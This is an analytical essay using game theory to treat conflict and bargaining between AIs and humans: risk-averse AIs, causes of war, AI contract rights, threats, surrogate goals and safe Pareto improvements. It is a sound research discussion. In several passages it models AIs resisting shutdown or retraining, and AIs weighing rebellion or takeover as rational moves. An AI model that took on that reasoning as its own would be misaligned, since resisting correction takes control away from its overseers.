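Powerful agents with bounded values can nearly all get what they want, but those with linear values may have little to gain beyond avoiding waste. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with many complicated goals will want all the remaining resources if even one goal is never fully satisfied, which is one reason to expect linear values. The AI could also keep using resources to become more certain of success, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, or to defend what it had made.

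Wealth has a similar effect on people who have both kinds of value. In an example from Forethought, satisfaction from basic goods rises with the square root of the money spent on them, so the x-th dollar adds about 1/(2√x). Each dollar spent on simulated copies adds 0.025. The gains are equal at x = 400, so someone with $500 spends $100 on copies, while someone with $10,000 spends $9,600. If future people are millions of times richer than people today, even a weak linear desire could determine how they use nearly everything they own.

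Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some people might want to own galaxies for non-moral reasons, such as having them as collector's items. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. They take this as weak evidence that people would not spend a much larger share of their wealth on altruistic ends even if they were vastly richer.

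There are also theoretical arguments for linear moral values. Many people think that the value of helping someone here should not depend on how many people live well in distant galaxies. Forethought points out that, among theories of population ethics that meet some standard conditions, only those that are linear in population size have this property. Even an agent whose values have diminishing returns may act as if they were linear, if it cares about the total amount of good in the universe and can change only a small part of it. If value is the square root of the number of units, going from 1,000,000 units to 1,000,100 adds about 0.05, and the next hundred add almost as much. This second argument doesn't apply to agents that care only about what they own or make.

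However, an agent that values paperclips linearly may not value matter linearly. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Anna Salamon on joint work with Carl Shulman, considers AIs that want copies of some genome up to a limit. If the limit is low, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10% chance of the whole. If the limit is about what the universe could hold, the AI takes the gamble. If the limit is far higher, the AI does best to bet on unknown physics that might give it vastly more resources. Doubling its matter would probably not double its chance of discovering such physics, so this AI also gets diminishing returns from matter. Salamon concludes that many possible AIs would be less driven to acquire resources than Omohundro's argument suggests. That depends on which limits are likely in practice, and nobody knows how training would set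 them.

An agent that always wants more can also be easy to bargain with. Suppose the staple agent values each of its first ten staples at 1 and each further staple at 0.001. It would take all 100 units if it could do so safely. But an even chance of getting all 100 or nothing is worth only (10 + 0.09)/2, or about 5, so it would rather have six units for certain, which are worth 6. The supplement's argument therefore gives humans good reason to fear an AI that has no need to bargain, but it doesn't show that an AI facing a real risk of defeat would reject a modest offer.

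Developers might be able to influence which kind of agent they get. Shulman proposed in 2010 that if safe AI proved infeasible, people could reduce the danger by building systems with resource demands that were cheap to satisfy. Elliott Thornley and MacAskill develop the idea in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They recommend training AIs to value w dollars at roughly

1 − e^(−0.01w),

which is 0.63 at $100, 0.98 at $400, and never more than 1. Suppose such an AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5, and that humans would keep a promise to pay it with probability 0.51. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI with linear values and the same chance of success would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

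These preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so Thornley and MacAskill see no obvious reason for an AI to reason its way out of them, even though they may look foolish. They report early experiments in which language models learned to avoid risk in small gambles and carried much of that caution over to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes. Developers cannot safely run the same test with a real opportunity to take over. The method also would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning, since even an agent with a bounded value prefers a 99% chance of everything to a 90% chance of being paid.

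## Why agents that would gain from peace may still fight

The argument that rational agents would never fight has two premises. Fighting uses up resources that both sides want, and both sides can foresee roughly who would win. They can therefore divide the resources in proportion to their chances of winning and share what the fight would have used up. If 100 units are at stake, the paperclip maximiser has a 60% chance of winning, and fighting would use up 10 units from each side, then both sides would expect to do better than by fighting if the paperclip maximiser got between 50 and 70 units. Intelligence seems to strengthen the argument, since smarter agents should be better at predicting how a war would go and at finding deals.

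Agents that dislike the waste of fighting may still fight because they disagree about the odds of winning, or because they agree about the odds but can't trust each other. Other agents don't mind the waste. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's theory to list the causes of costly conflict, and argues that the list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. An agent can end up in such a conflict even if it makes the best choice given what it knows.

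### Disagreement about the odds

Suppose the paperclip maximiser doesn't know how strong its rival is. A weak staple maximiser would win a war for the 100 units with probability 0.2, and a strong one with probability 0.6. Since war costs each side 10 units, a weak rival will accept any offer of at least 10 units, and a strong one will accept any offer of at least 50. The paperclip maximiser can make one offer. If it offers 50 units, either kind of rival accepts, and the paperclip maximiser keeps 50. If it offers 10, a weak rival accepts, leaving the paperclip maximiser with 90, but a strong one fights, and the paperclip maximiser can expect only 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

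If the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is strong, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75, so it makes that offer. One time in four, the offer leads to a war worth 30 to the agent and 50 to its rival, although both would have preferred a 40–60 split. The low offer remains the better choice as long as the chance of facing a strong rival is below two thirds.

A strong staple maximiser needs to prove its strength, because a weak one would also claim to be strong. If strength is easy to prove, rivals will assume that an agent offering no proof is weak, so every agent except the weakest has a reason to disclose. Clifton notes that agents may still withhold proof if it would also expose a vulnerability. For example, an agent with a secret weapon may be unable to prove that the weapon works without showing its enemy how to counter it.

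The agents may also be confident but disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the paperclip maximiser puts its own chance of winning at 80%, while the staple maximiser puts its own at 70%. They will insist on at least 70 and 60 units respectively, which is 30 more than exist. Because a war would use up 20 units, both could accept a division if their estimates added up to 120% or less, but these add up to 150%.

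Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about the odds of winning a war more than human enemies do. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. No such war has ever happened, biological weapons may not harm software, and AIs might make military decisions within nanoseconds. These points mainly show that the odds are hard to estimate, and that alone is not enough to cause a war. If both sides put the odds at 50% because neither can estimate them, they still have a range of settlements to choose from.

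Goldstein accepts this and adds reasons why the two estimates might diverge. People who think of AIs as docile tools may be nearly certain of winning. Bluffing works better when neither side knows much. AIs and humans may also analyse the same evidence differently, in which case sharing it would not bring their estimates together. Goldstein therefore suggests building AIs that analyse data as humans do, measuring AI capabilities better, and running war games that include AI systems.

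### Promises that nobody enforces

Now suppose that both agents know the odds and agree on a 60–40 split, but an agent that attacked without warning would win with probability 0.9. A surprise attack is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to the attacker and 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to its victim. If both attack at once, the war is worth 50 to the paperclip maximiser and 30 to the staple maximiser, as before.

The paperclip maximiser does better by attacking, whether or not its rival attacks. It gets 80 instead of 60 against a peaceful rival, and 50 instead of nothing against an attacker. The staple maximiser also gains by attacking in either case, so they fight, although both would have preferred to keep the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid fighting, they need some way to bind themselves to the agreement. More information would not help, because neither agent is mistaken about anything.

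Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs will probably face the same dilemma under present law. They consider AIs strong enough to have a chance of escaping human control, but not a certainty. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. An attack by AIs is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

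| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, a total of 2,000 when 6,000 was available. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. That order reflects their assumptions that a successful attacker takes over the loser's resources, attacks destroy some of what exists, striking is better than waiting to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one.

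The law treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and it has the legal right to make the replacement. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would then take the company's side. The company gets most of the benefit from replacing the AI but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else. Models that treat humanity as a single player tend to leave out this mismatch, because a single player would weigh the whole risk.

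The dilemma depends on how much a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. If such an attack were worth less than 3,000, two sides that expected peace would have no reason to break it. Treating a company's decision to retrain a model as the same kind of move as an attempt to destroy all AIs also makes the conflict look more total than it may be. In a 2024 draft of the article, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

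### Contracts between humans and AIs

Threatening to punish misbehaving AIs would not change the payoffs much, because these AIs already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. In their example, humans respect that right but still make AIs work for them, which gives humans 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The arrangement is stable because the AIs get more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting, and humans get more than the 3,000 expected from leaving the AIs alone.

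But the two figures add up to the 5,000 that humans would have gained from a successful attack. If that total were 3,999, humans could not give the AIs 1,000 and keep 3,000, so no version of the right would work. AIs also have reason to doubt the promise, since every concession to them reduces humans' payoff by the same amount.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce millions of small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future trade.

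In the draft's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades a side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. This calculation assumes that distant trades are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is always less than the gain from attacking. Trading can be worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. That may be realistic if trades are frequent, and the limit is higher if each trade is worth more than 3.

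In the example, the gain from an attack also stays at 5,000 however long the two sides have traded. But trade that makes both sides richer makes each a more valuable target.

Contracts don't remove the possibility of war either. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 14,000, more than 10% is enough.

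Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence from human conflicts that trade can promote peace. There is less violence today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

Humans would also need to keep having something to sell. Even if AIs became better at every job, they might still hire humans in order to save their scarcest resource for other uses. For example, an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since human labor doesn't use up chips. If it is short of energy instead, it has a reason to do the work itself and take the energy that humans need to live. The proposal therefore protects humans most while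 AIs still depend on them, as Mohseni's model of bargaining would also suggest.

### A balance of power that is about to change

An agent may attack now because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose that the two maximisers have 100 units to divide today and another 100 in ten years, and that a war today would decide who gets all 200. The paperclip maximiser would win a war today with probability 0.9, but in ten years its chance will be only 0.2. War today is worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 to it.

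To keep the peace, the staple maximiser could give the paperclip maximiser all of today's 100 units. But in ten years the staple maximiser would fight rather than accept less than 70 units, so the paperclip maximiser could expect at most 30 then. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 units to the paperclip maximiser, less than it expects from war, so it attacks. Both agents would have preferred a lasting agreement that gave the paperclip maximiser 180 of the 200 units and left 20 for the staple maximiser, to which war is worth only 10. But the staple maximiser would have to accept those 20 units in ten years, when it could get 70 by fighting, and it has no way to bind its future self.

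A smaller shift need not lead to war. If the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.7, it could expect up to 80 units in ten years, and peace could be worth as much as 180 to it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power are central to explaining war.

In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, Goldstein argues that shifts in power between humans and AIs will be unusually large and sudden. AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly. AIs that help improve AI could make progress even faster. Goldstein compares the danger to that of 1914, when some scholars think Germany went to war to stop Russia from gaining on it. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason.

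Fast progress creates a motive for a preventive war only if the declining side thinks it can still win and expects to do badly under the new balance of power. Goldstein notes that a rising power content with the existing arrangement, perhaps because it profits from trade, may have less reason to demand a new one. Gradual change also leaves more time for concessions. Goldstein's main remedy is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow and how much AIs can improve one another.

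Some bargains would change the balance of power. If humans persuade an AI to accept an off-switch, the AI becomes weaker in every later negotiation, while letting it improve itself weakens the humans. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power somewhat. Humans could offer the AI something else in return for accepting the switch, but the AI would have to trust them to keep providing it once they could turn the AI off.

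Disputes over things that can't be divided often result from the same lack of trust. The two sides can draw lots, but the loser may still fight. Powell therefore treated indivisibility as a commitment problem, and Clifton lists it as a separate cause only where the agents cannot use a lottery.

### Demands that cannot both be met

Binding commitments solve many of these problems but create another. Suppose each maximiser can commit to a minimum demand before it knows what the other has done. The paperclip maximiser considers demanding 68 of the 100 units. It thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival has made no commitment and will give way, and a 20% chance that the demand will lead to war. The expected value of the demand is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 50 = 64.4, more than the 60 it would get from ordinary negotiation.

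The staple maximiser reasons in the same way. A binding demand for 48 units is worth 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 30 = 44.4 to it, which is more than 40. Both agents commit, each making the best choice given its beliefs, but both beliefs turn out to be wrong. Their demands add up to 116 units, and they fight a war from which the staple maximiser expects 30 units and its opponent expects 50.

An agent that commits first, and makes sure its rival knows, can claim nearly the whole bargaining range, so both agents have a reason to hurry. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has called this the commitment races problem. An agent may gain by committing before it has thought carefully, and may even prefer not to learn what its rival has done. If the paperclip maximiser knew that the staple maximiser had already committed to demanding 48 units, its best reply would be to accept 52, but without that knowledge it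 might demand more. Very capable agents could make terrible commitments while they were still learning to reason about one another.

Coordination can also fail after a war has begun. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a side expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

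Schelling argued that enemies often restrain their fighting by relying on focal points, which are limits obvious enough that each side expects the other to notice them. Examples include a shoreline, a national border, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would have few of them. Human armies have a reason to spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians to lose, but AIs may have no civilians, since any AI might take part in fighting. AIs may also be immune to poison gas and have no cities, so they may have little reason to observe limits on gas attacks or on bombing cities.

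This explains better why a war might escalate than why it would begin. The two sides might also find their own ways to limit a war. AIs need data centres, which have fixed locations, and Goldstein mentions a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard that could pair each human city with a computing cluster of similar importance. The pairing would work badly if the clusters were inside the cities. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect.

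### Agents that do not mind the damage

The case for peace also depends on both agents regretting what a war destroys. A paperclip minimiser doesn't, because it gains from every paperclip its rival loses. Clifton considers such pure spite unlikely. Milder spite is more plausible, and it makes the other causes of war more dangerous.

For example, if the staple maximiser counts each paperclip as a loss of one staple, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 50–60. A disagreement about the odds can then rule out a deal once it exceeds 10 percentage points, instead of 20.

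Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. If one such agent insists on 60 units and the other on 50, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to. Being more intelligent would not help them avoid conflict, because each prefers fighting to any deal the other would accept.

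Developers could produce spiteful values by accident. An agent rewarded in training for beating its opponents, rather than for how much it makes, gains by giving up five of its own staples to destroy ten of an opponent's paperclips. An AI that learns its values from human behaviour might also copy biases that people would not endorse on reflection. Clifton suggests removing training environments that reward harming others and testing specifically for spiteful behaviour.

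### What inspection and conditional programs could fix

Software agents may have ways to make peace that people and states lack. An AI could let a rival examine a copy of it to check its strength, goals and commitments. If revealing everything would be dangerous, each AI could send a copy, and the copies could examine each other and report back only what the two sides need to know to reach an agreement.

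Clifton gives an example in which an agent has two pieces of private information, its military strength and the design of a secret weapon. The agent reveals both on condition that the other side has committed not to use the design against it, so a strong agent can reveal its strength without losing its advantage. The two sides then settle the dispute by a lottery, which each side has the same chance of winning as it would a war. Clifton cites a 2022 result by Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton that an efficient equilibrium always exists when agents can disclose and commit conditionally in this way.

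Agents can escape the prisoner's dilemma by acting through programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this idea in 2004 under the name "program equilibrium". Suppose each maximiser hands over its decisions to a program that keeps the 60–40 split if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise attacks. If both use this program, they keep the peace. Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other side would then attack, leaving the paperclip maximiser with at most 50 units instead of 60, or the staple maximiser with at most 30 instead of 40.

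But a program demanding a 55–45 split would work just as well, and so would one demanding 65–35. If the agents choose different versions, their code doesn't match and they fight. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. Conditional programs therefore make a promise credible but don't determine which promise the agents make. The table shows how far disclosure and commitment can each deal with the causes of war.

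| Cause of war | Proof of private information | Binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength | Removes it, if proof is safe | Can make proof safe |
| Fear of surprise attack | Little help | Remove it |
| Shifting power | Little help | Remove it |
| Indivisible prize | Little help | Remove it, if a lottery is possible |
| Incompatible demands | Helps if it comes before both commit | Can make it worse |
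| Pure spite | No help | No help |

Agents could reduce the risk of incompatible demands by adding fallback rules to their commitments. If their first demands clash, they bargain a second time, and if those demands clash too, a third. Under another proposal, the safe Pareto improvement, agents whose demands clash engage in a less harmful conflict than they otherwise would. Both approaches still require the agents to adopt compatible fallbacks, but they give the agents more than one chance to avoid a war.

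The remedies may also arrive too late. An AI might be able to start a destructive war long before it could inspect a rival's mind or build a more transparent successor. Building that successor might also take so long that a less scrupulous rival gets ahead. Very complex societies of AIs might have no short description of how willing they were to fight, so a rival could find out only by running simulations that take a lot of computation. Partial improvements can also make things worse. Clifton points out that an agent whose threats have become more believable may make more threats, and so end up carrying out more of them.

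### How language models negotiate under pressure

The theory predicts that finding a good deal and reaching it are separate problems. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., November 2026) tested both in 19 language models, though in a much gentler setting than a war. Thirty of its 240 tasks were about handling conflict. In these, the model had to divide resources with a teammate, and the researchers told it to seek the highest combined score for both sides.

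Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in every run when they worked alone and could see what both sides needed, partly because the benchmark scores a model only on tasks it can solve alone. With a cooperative teammate, they found the best split in 84% of runs. When the teammate pushed for its own split, tried to make them feel guilty and threatened to walk away, they reached the best split in 22% of runs. They met all the criteria for success, which included how they handled the teammate, in 14% of those runs.

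In one task, two groups shared food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points in total. When its teammate, the other group's leader, threatened to leave, it accepted a split worth 37. Under pressure, the five models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 81%. Longer reasoning made them slightly more likely to give in. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in in 90% of runs at its default setting and 96% when it reasoned more.

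Despite these failures, the leading models' agreements under pressure averaged 95% of the best possible combined score, and almost every run ended in an agreement. The models were too accommodating, which is nearly the opposite of what starts a war. But the experiment shows that a model that can calculate the best deal may fail to secure it when the other side makes threats, so the ability to calculate is poor evidence of how a negotiation will end.

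The study by Wu and colleagues provides only limited evidence about agents with incompatible terminal values. The model's assigned goal was to help both sides, its teammate followed a script and had no goals, and neither could attack the other or seize its resources. The results do resemble the theory's prediction that standing firm risks losing an agreement. Across 18 models, runs in which the model held firm but missed full success ended in a valid agreement 61% of the time, compared with 97% of runs in which it gave in. The agreements were about equally good, at 92% of the best combined score when the model held firm and 93% when it gave in. The comparison doesn't prove that firmness caused the breakdowns, because the two groups of runs differ in their models and tasks.

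## Threats against what the other side values

A competitor harms its rival only as a side effect. If the paperclip maximiser takes ten units of matter from the staple maximiser, the world will have ten fewer staples, but the paperclip maximiser wanted the matter for paperclips and would have taken it even if nobody cared about staples. A threatener, by contrast, says it will make the world worse by its rival's values unless the rival gives it something. Causing the harm is of no use to the threatener and usually uses up some of its resources, so it would have no reason to do so if there were nobody to influence.

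The number of staples can't fall below zero, so the worst anyone can threaten to do to the staple maximiser is leave it with none. It would be just as badly off if a competitor took all 100 units.

An agent that cares about suffering can lose more than the staple maximiser can. Suppose the staple maximiser is replaced by a compassionate agent that counts one point for each unit of matter that supports happy lives, and minus ten for each unit that anyone uses to create suffering. If the paperclip maximiser takes everything and makes 100 paperclips, the compassionate agent scores zero. If the paperclip maximiser makes 95 paperclips and uses the other five units to create suffering, the compassionate agent scores −50. The paperclip maximiser would not do this in ordinary competition, because it has no interest in suffering and would lose five paperclips, but it might do so to carry out a threat.

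Suppose the paperclip maximiser holds 60 units and the compassionate agent holds 40. The paperclip maximiser demands 20 of those 40 units and commits itself to using five of its own to create suffering if it doesn't get them. The compassionate agent scores 20 if it hands them over. If it refuses and the paperclip maximiser carries out the threat, the suffering lowers its score by 50, from 40 to −10. The paperclip maximiser gains 20 units if its rival complies and loses five if it doesn't, so it expects to gain from the threat whenever the chance of compliance is above 5/25, or 20%. At 80%, it expects to gain 15 units, while the compassionate agent's expected score falls from 40 to 14.

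A threatener executes a threat when the target refuses its demand. By then, carrying out the threat brings no direct benefit, so the threatener has reason to follow through only if it committed to do so earlier or has a reputation to protect. If a target has visibly bound itself to refuse, nobody has a reason to threaten it. Threats can still be carried out if each side misjudges the other, or if both make incompatible commitments before either learns what the other has done.

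In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill contrast threats with moral trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources to use for something he thinks worthless. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas a trade gives neither party reason to think this about the other.

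### Choosing threats to improve a bargain

Nash's 1950 bargaining solution takes as given the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the two sides fail to agree. In 1953 he extended the theory so that the two sides' threats determine it. Each side first picks a threat, and the two then tell each other what they have picked. Each then demands a payoff. If both demands can be met at once, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. Nash argued that rational players would settle on his earlier solution, with the threatened outcome as the disagreement point, and that each would choose its threat with this in mind.

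For two linear maximisers with 100 units to divide, the result is simple. If the threats would leave the paperclip maximiser with d₁ units and the staple maximiser with d₂, the paperclip maximiser's share in the settlement is

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

A threat that, if carried out, would leave its maker c units worse off and the other side h units worse off therefore moves the split by (h − c)/2 in the maker's favour.

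Suppose an ordinary war is again worth 50 units to the paperclip maximiser and 30 to the staple maximiser. The paperclip maximiser could also threaten to wreck its rival's mines. Wrecking them would lower the war's value by 5 units for itself and 20 for its rival. The staple maximiser could threaten to wreck its rival's refineries, and doing so would lower the war's value by 5 units for itself and 30 for the paperclip maximiser. In each pair of numbers below, the paperclip maximiser's comes first.

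| Who adds a threat | Value of no deal | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 and 30 | 60 and 40 |
| Paperclip maximiser | 45 and 10 | 67.5 and 32.5 |
| Staple maximiser | 20 and 25 | 47.5 and 52.5 |
| Both | 15 and 5 | 55 and 45 |

Each agent does better by adding its threat, whatever the other does, so both add one. The final split is only five units from the original, but a breakdown would now leave the agents with a combined total of 20 units instead of 80.

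In Nash's model, both sides know everything relevant, so they always reach an agreement. The model explains why agents would prepare terrible threats and how these threats shift a settlement, but not why anyone would carry one out. Agents carry out threats only when they make one of the mistakes that also lead to war, and the threats they have prepared make the mistake more destructive.

Caring strongly about suffering weakens an agent's position in this kind of bargaining. An opponent can use five units of matter to do 50 points of harm to the compassionate agent, so threatening to do this moves the split by 22.5 units in the opponent's favor.

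### How much executed threats could cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that executed threats could cancel most of the value of a future in which groups with different values bargain with one another, even if the threats used up only a small share of resources. Let t be that share, and suppose each unit spent on a threat does k times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The total value, as a fraction of what it could have been, is then

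(1 − t) − kt.

If k is 1, threats must take up half of all resources to cancel everything good. If k is 10, as for the compassionate agent, about 9% is enough, and if k is 99, 1% is enough.

The essay gives several reasons why k might be large. Some moral views hold that suffering matters more than happiness. Terrible things might also take far fewer resources to create than anything that would make up for them. On other views, goods and bads add up separately, and only the goods have an upper limit. A civilisation already near that limit could grow a thousandfold without becoming noticeably better, while the harm from a fixed share of executed threats would also grow a thousandfold. If the bads have a limit of the same size, a large future would probably reach both limits, and its net value would be about zero. The least vulnerable views the essay considers are those that cap value, count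 goods and bads together, and don't give bads much extra weight.

Even threats that nobody carries out could do damage. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept one or that it would last.

They do not estimate how common executed threats would be, and they say they have not looked into the question deeply. Little public research exists, partly because researchers worry that publishing work on threats could encourage some. The argument therefore shows how sensitive many views are to a small amount of harm from executed threats, but not that such harm is likely. That sensitivity is still a good reason to look for easy ways to prevent the harm.

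### Surrogate goals

One proposal leaves the threats in place and tries to make them harmless. An agent adds to its values a goal it didn't previously care about, in the hope that threateners will target that instead. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a short history from the Center on Long-Term Risk, credits the idea to unpublished work from 2016 by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. Baumann named the idea in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and gave the example of a strong wish that nobody ever make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across.

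The compassionate agent could apply this idea by changing its values before anyone threatens it, so that it minds such a sphere exactly as much as it minds five units of suffering, and proving to others that it has done so. Suppose a sphere also takes five units to make, and the paperclip maximiser demands 20 units and threatens to make one. The compassionate agent takes this as seriously as the original threat, so it still hands over the 20 units 80% of the time. In the other 20%, the paperclip maximiser makes its sphere and nobody suffers. The compassionate agent then scores 40 instead of −10 by its original values, which raises its expected score from 14 to 24. The paperclip maximiser still expects to gain 15 units, so it has no reason to object.

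An agent with a surrogate goal still loses resources to extortion. Baumann presents surrogate goals only as a way to avoid the worst outcomes, and says agents could combine them with other defences.

The surrogate goal also must not change how the agent behaves when nobody is making threats. Platinum spheres of that size hardly ever occur, so an agent that hates them can act as before unless somebody threatens to make one. An agent could also care about spheres only when somebody makes one to carry out a threat, but it would then have to tell threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers difficult. The surrogate goal must not overlap with the original goal either. Somebody who fears death gains nothing by adopting the surrogate goal of preventing murder, because a death threat would target both. It also helps if the agent considers bigger spheres worse, because a threatener who wants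 to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat against the original goal.

A threatener may ignore the surrogate because it thinks the new goal is a trick, or it may threaten both goals at once to apply more pressure. A death threat against Alice also puts pressure on her relatives if they want her to live, while a threat to make her sphere affects only Alice. Baumann replies that an agent whose surrogate fails is no worse off, since it still cares about its original goal and responds to threats against that goal as before. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out that an agent that minds both threats equally leaves the threatener indifferent between them. Making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat would give the threatener a reason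 to target the surrogate, but the agent could then respond worse to a threatener too incompetent to notice the surrogate.

Surrogate goals may also invite more threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as one of two main obstacles, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener that privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance in reputation.

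Suppose that every threatener would lose five units by creating suffering, but that half would lose three by making a sphere and the other half seven. Those who would lose seven keep threatening suffering, so the surrogate doesn't protect the agent from them. For those who would lose three, a threat is now worth making if the chance that the agent gives in is above 13%, down from 20%, so some will make threats they wouldn't have made before. If the agent gave in to sphere threats more often to get those who would lose seven to switch to them, it would make threats more profitable for every threatener.

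An agent could choose a surrogate goal that makes threats less profitable, but threateners might then punish it for the change by targeting its original goal. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal that is exactly as attractive to threateners as the original, but accepts that this is hard because the resources needed to make a threat vary between threateners and over time.

Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that the modified agent wouldn't be stable. Once it truly hates platinum spheres, it has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect itself from threats involving them, or to delete the sphere goal altogether. Baumann thinks the agent could commit itself to making no further changes, though it isn't clear how to build such a commitment without blocking useful changes too.

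### Safe Pareto improvements

The same idea can work when both sides make demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each representative decides whether to demand the desert and whether to arm. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim, so both representatives will arm. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a war worth −3 to each.

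The countries can't agree on who gets the desert, but they can still avoid war by giving their representatives new instructions. Neither representative may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Aliceland's numbers come first in the table.

| Representatives' choices | Result with armies | Score under the new instructions | Real result without armies |
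|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Where they would have started a war, the countries now get 1 each, and every other result stays the same. Neither country can end up worse off, whatever the chance of war was, so Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. For example, if each representative had demanded the desert a quarter of the time, each country's expected payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. A surrogate goal is a special case in which one side changes its agent's values and the other side can carry on as before.

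Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed Aliceland. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions can be an equilibrium, as long as the representatives' usual play gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

The argument rests on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and that the presence of such actions doesn't affect their choices. The second is that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. The second is more doubtful, because Schelling's work on focal points suggests that names and context influence what people choose. A representative that knows nobody will really die might demand the desert more readily, despite its instructions.

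The countries may also have several safe improvements to choose from. If one improvement let Aliceland annex the desert peacefully whenever both sides made demands, Aliceland would prefer it and Bobbesia would not, so they would have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this, but point out that a country can still gain by accepting whichever improvement the other side proposes.

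### Agents that expect to win

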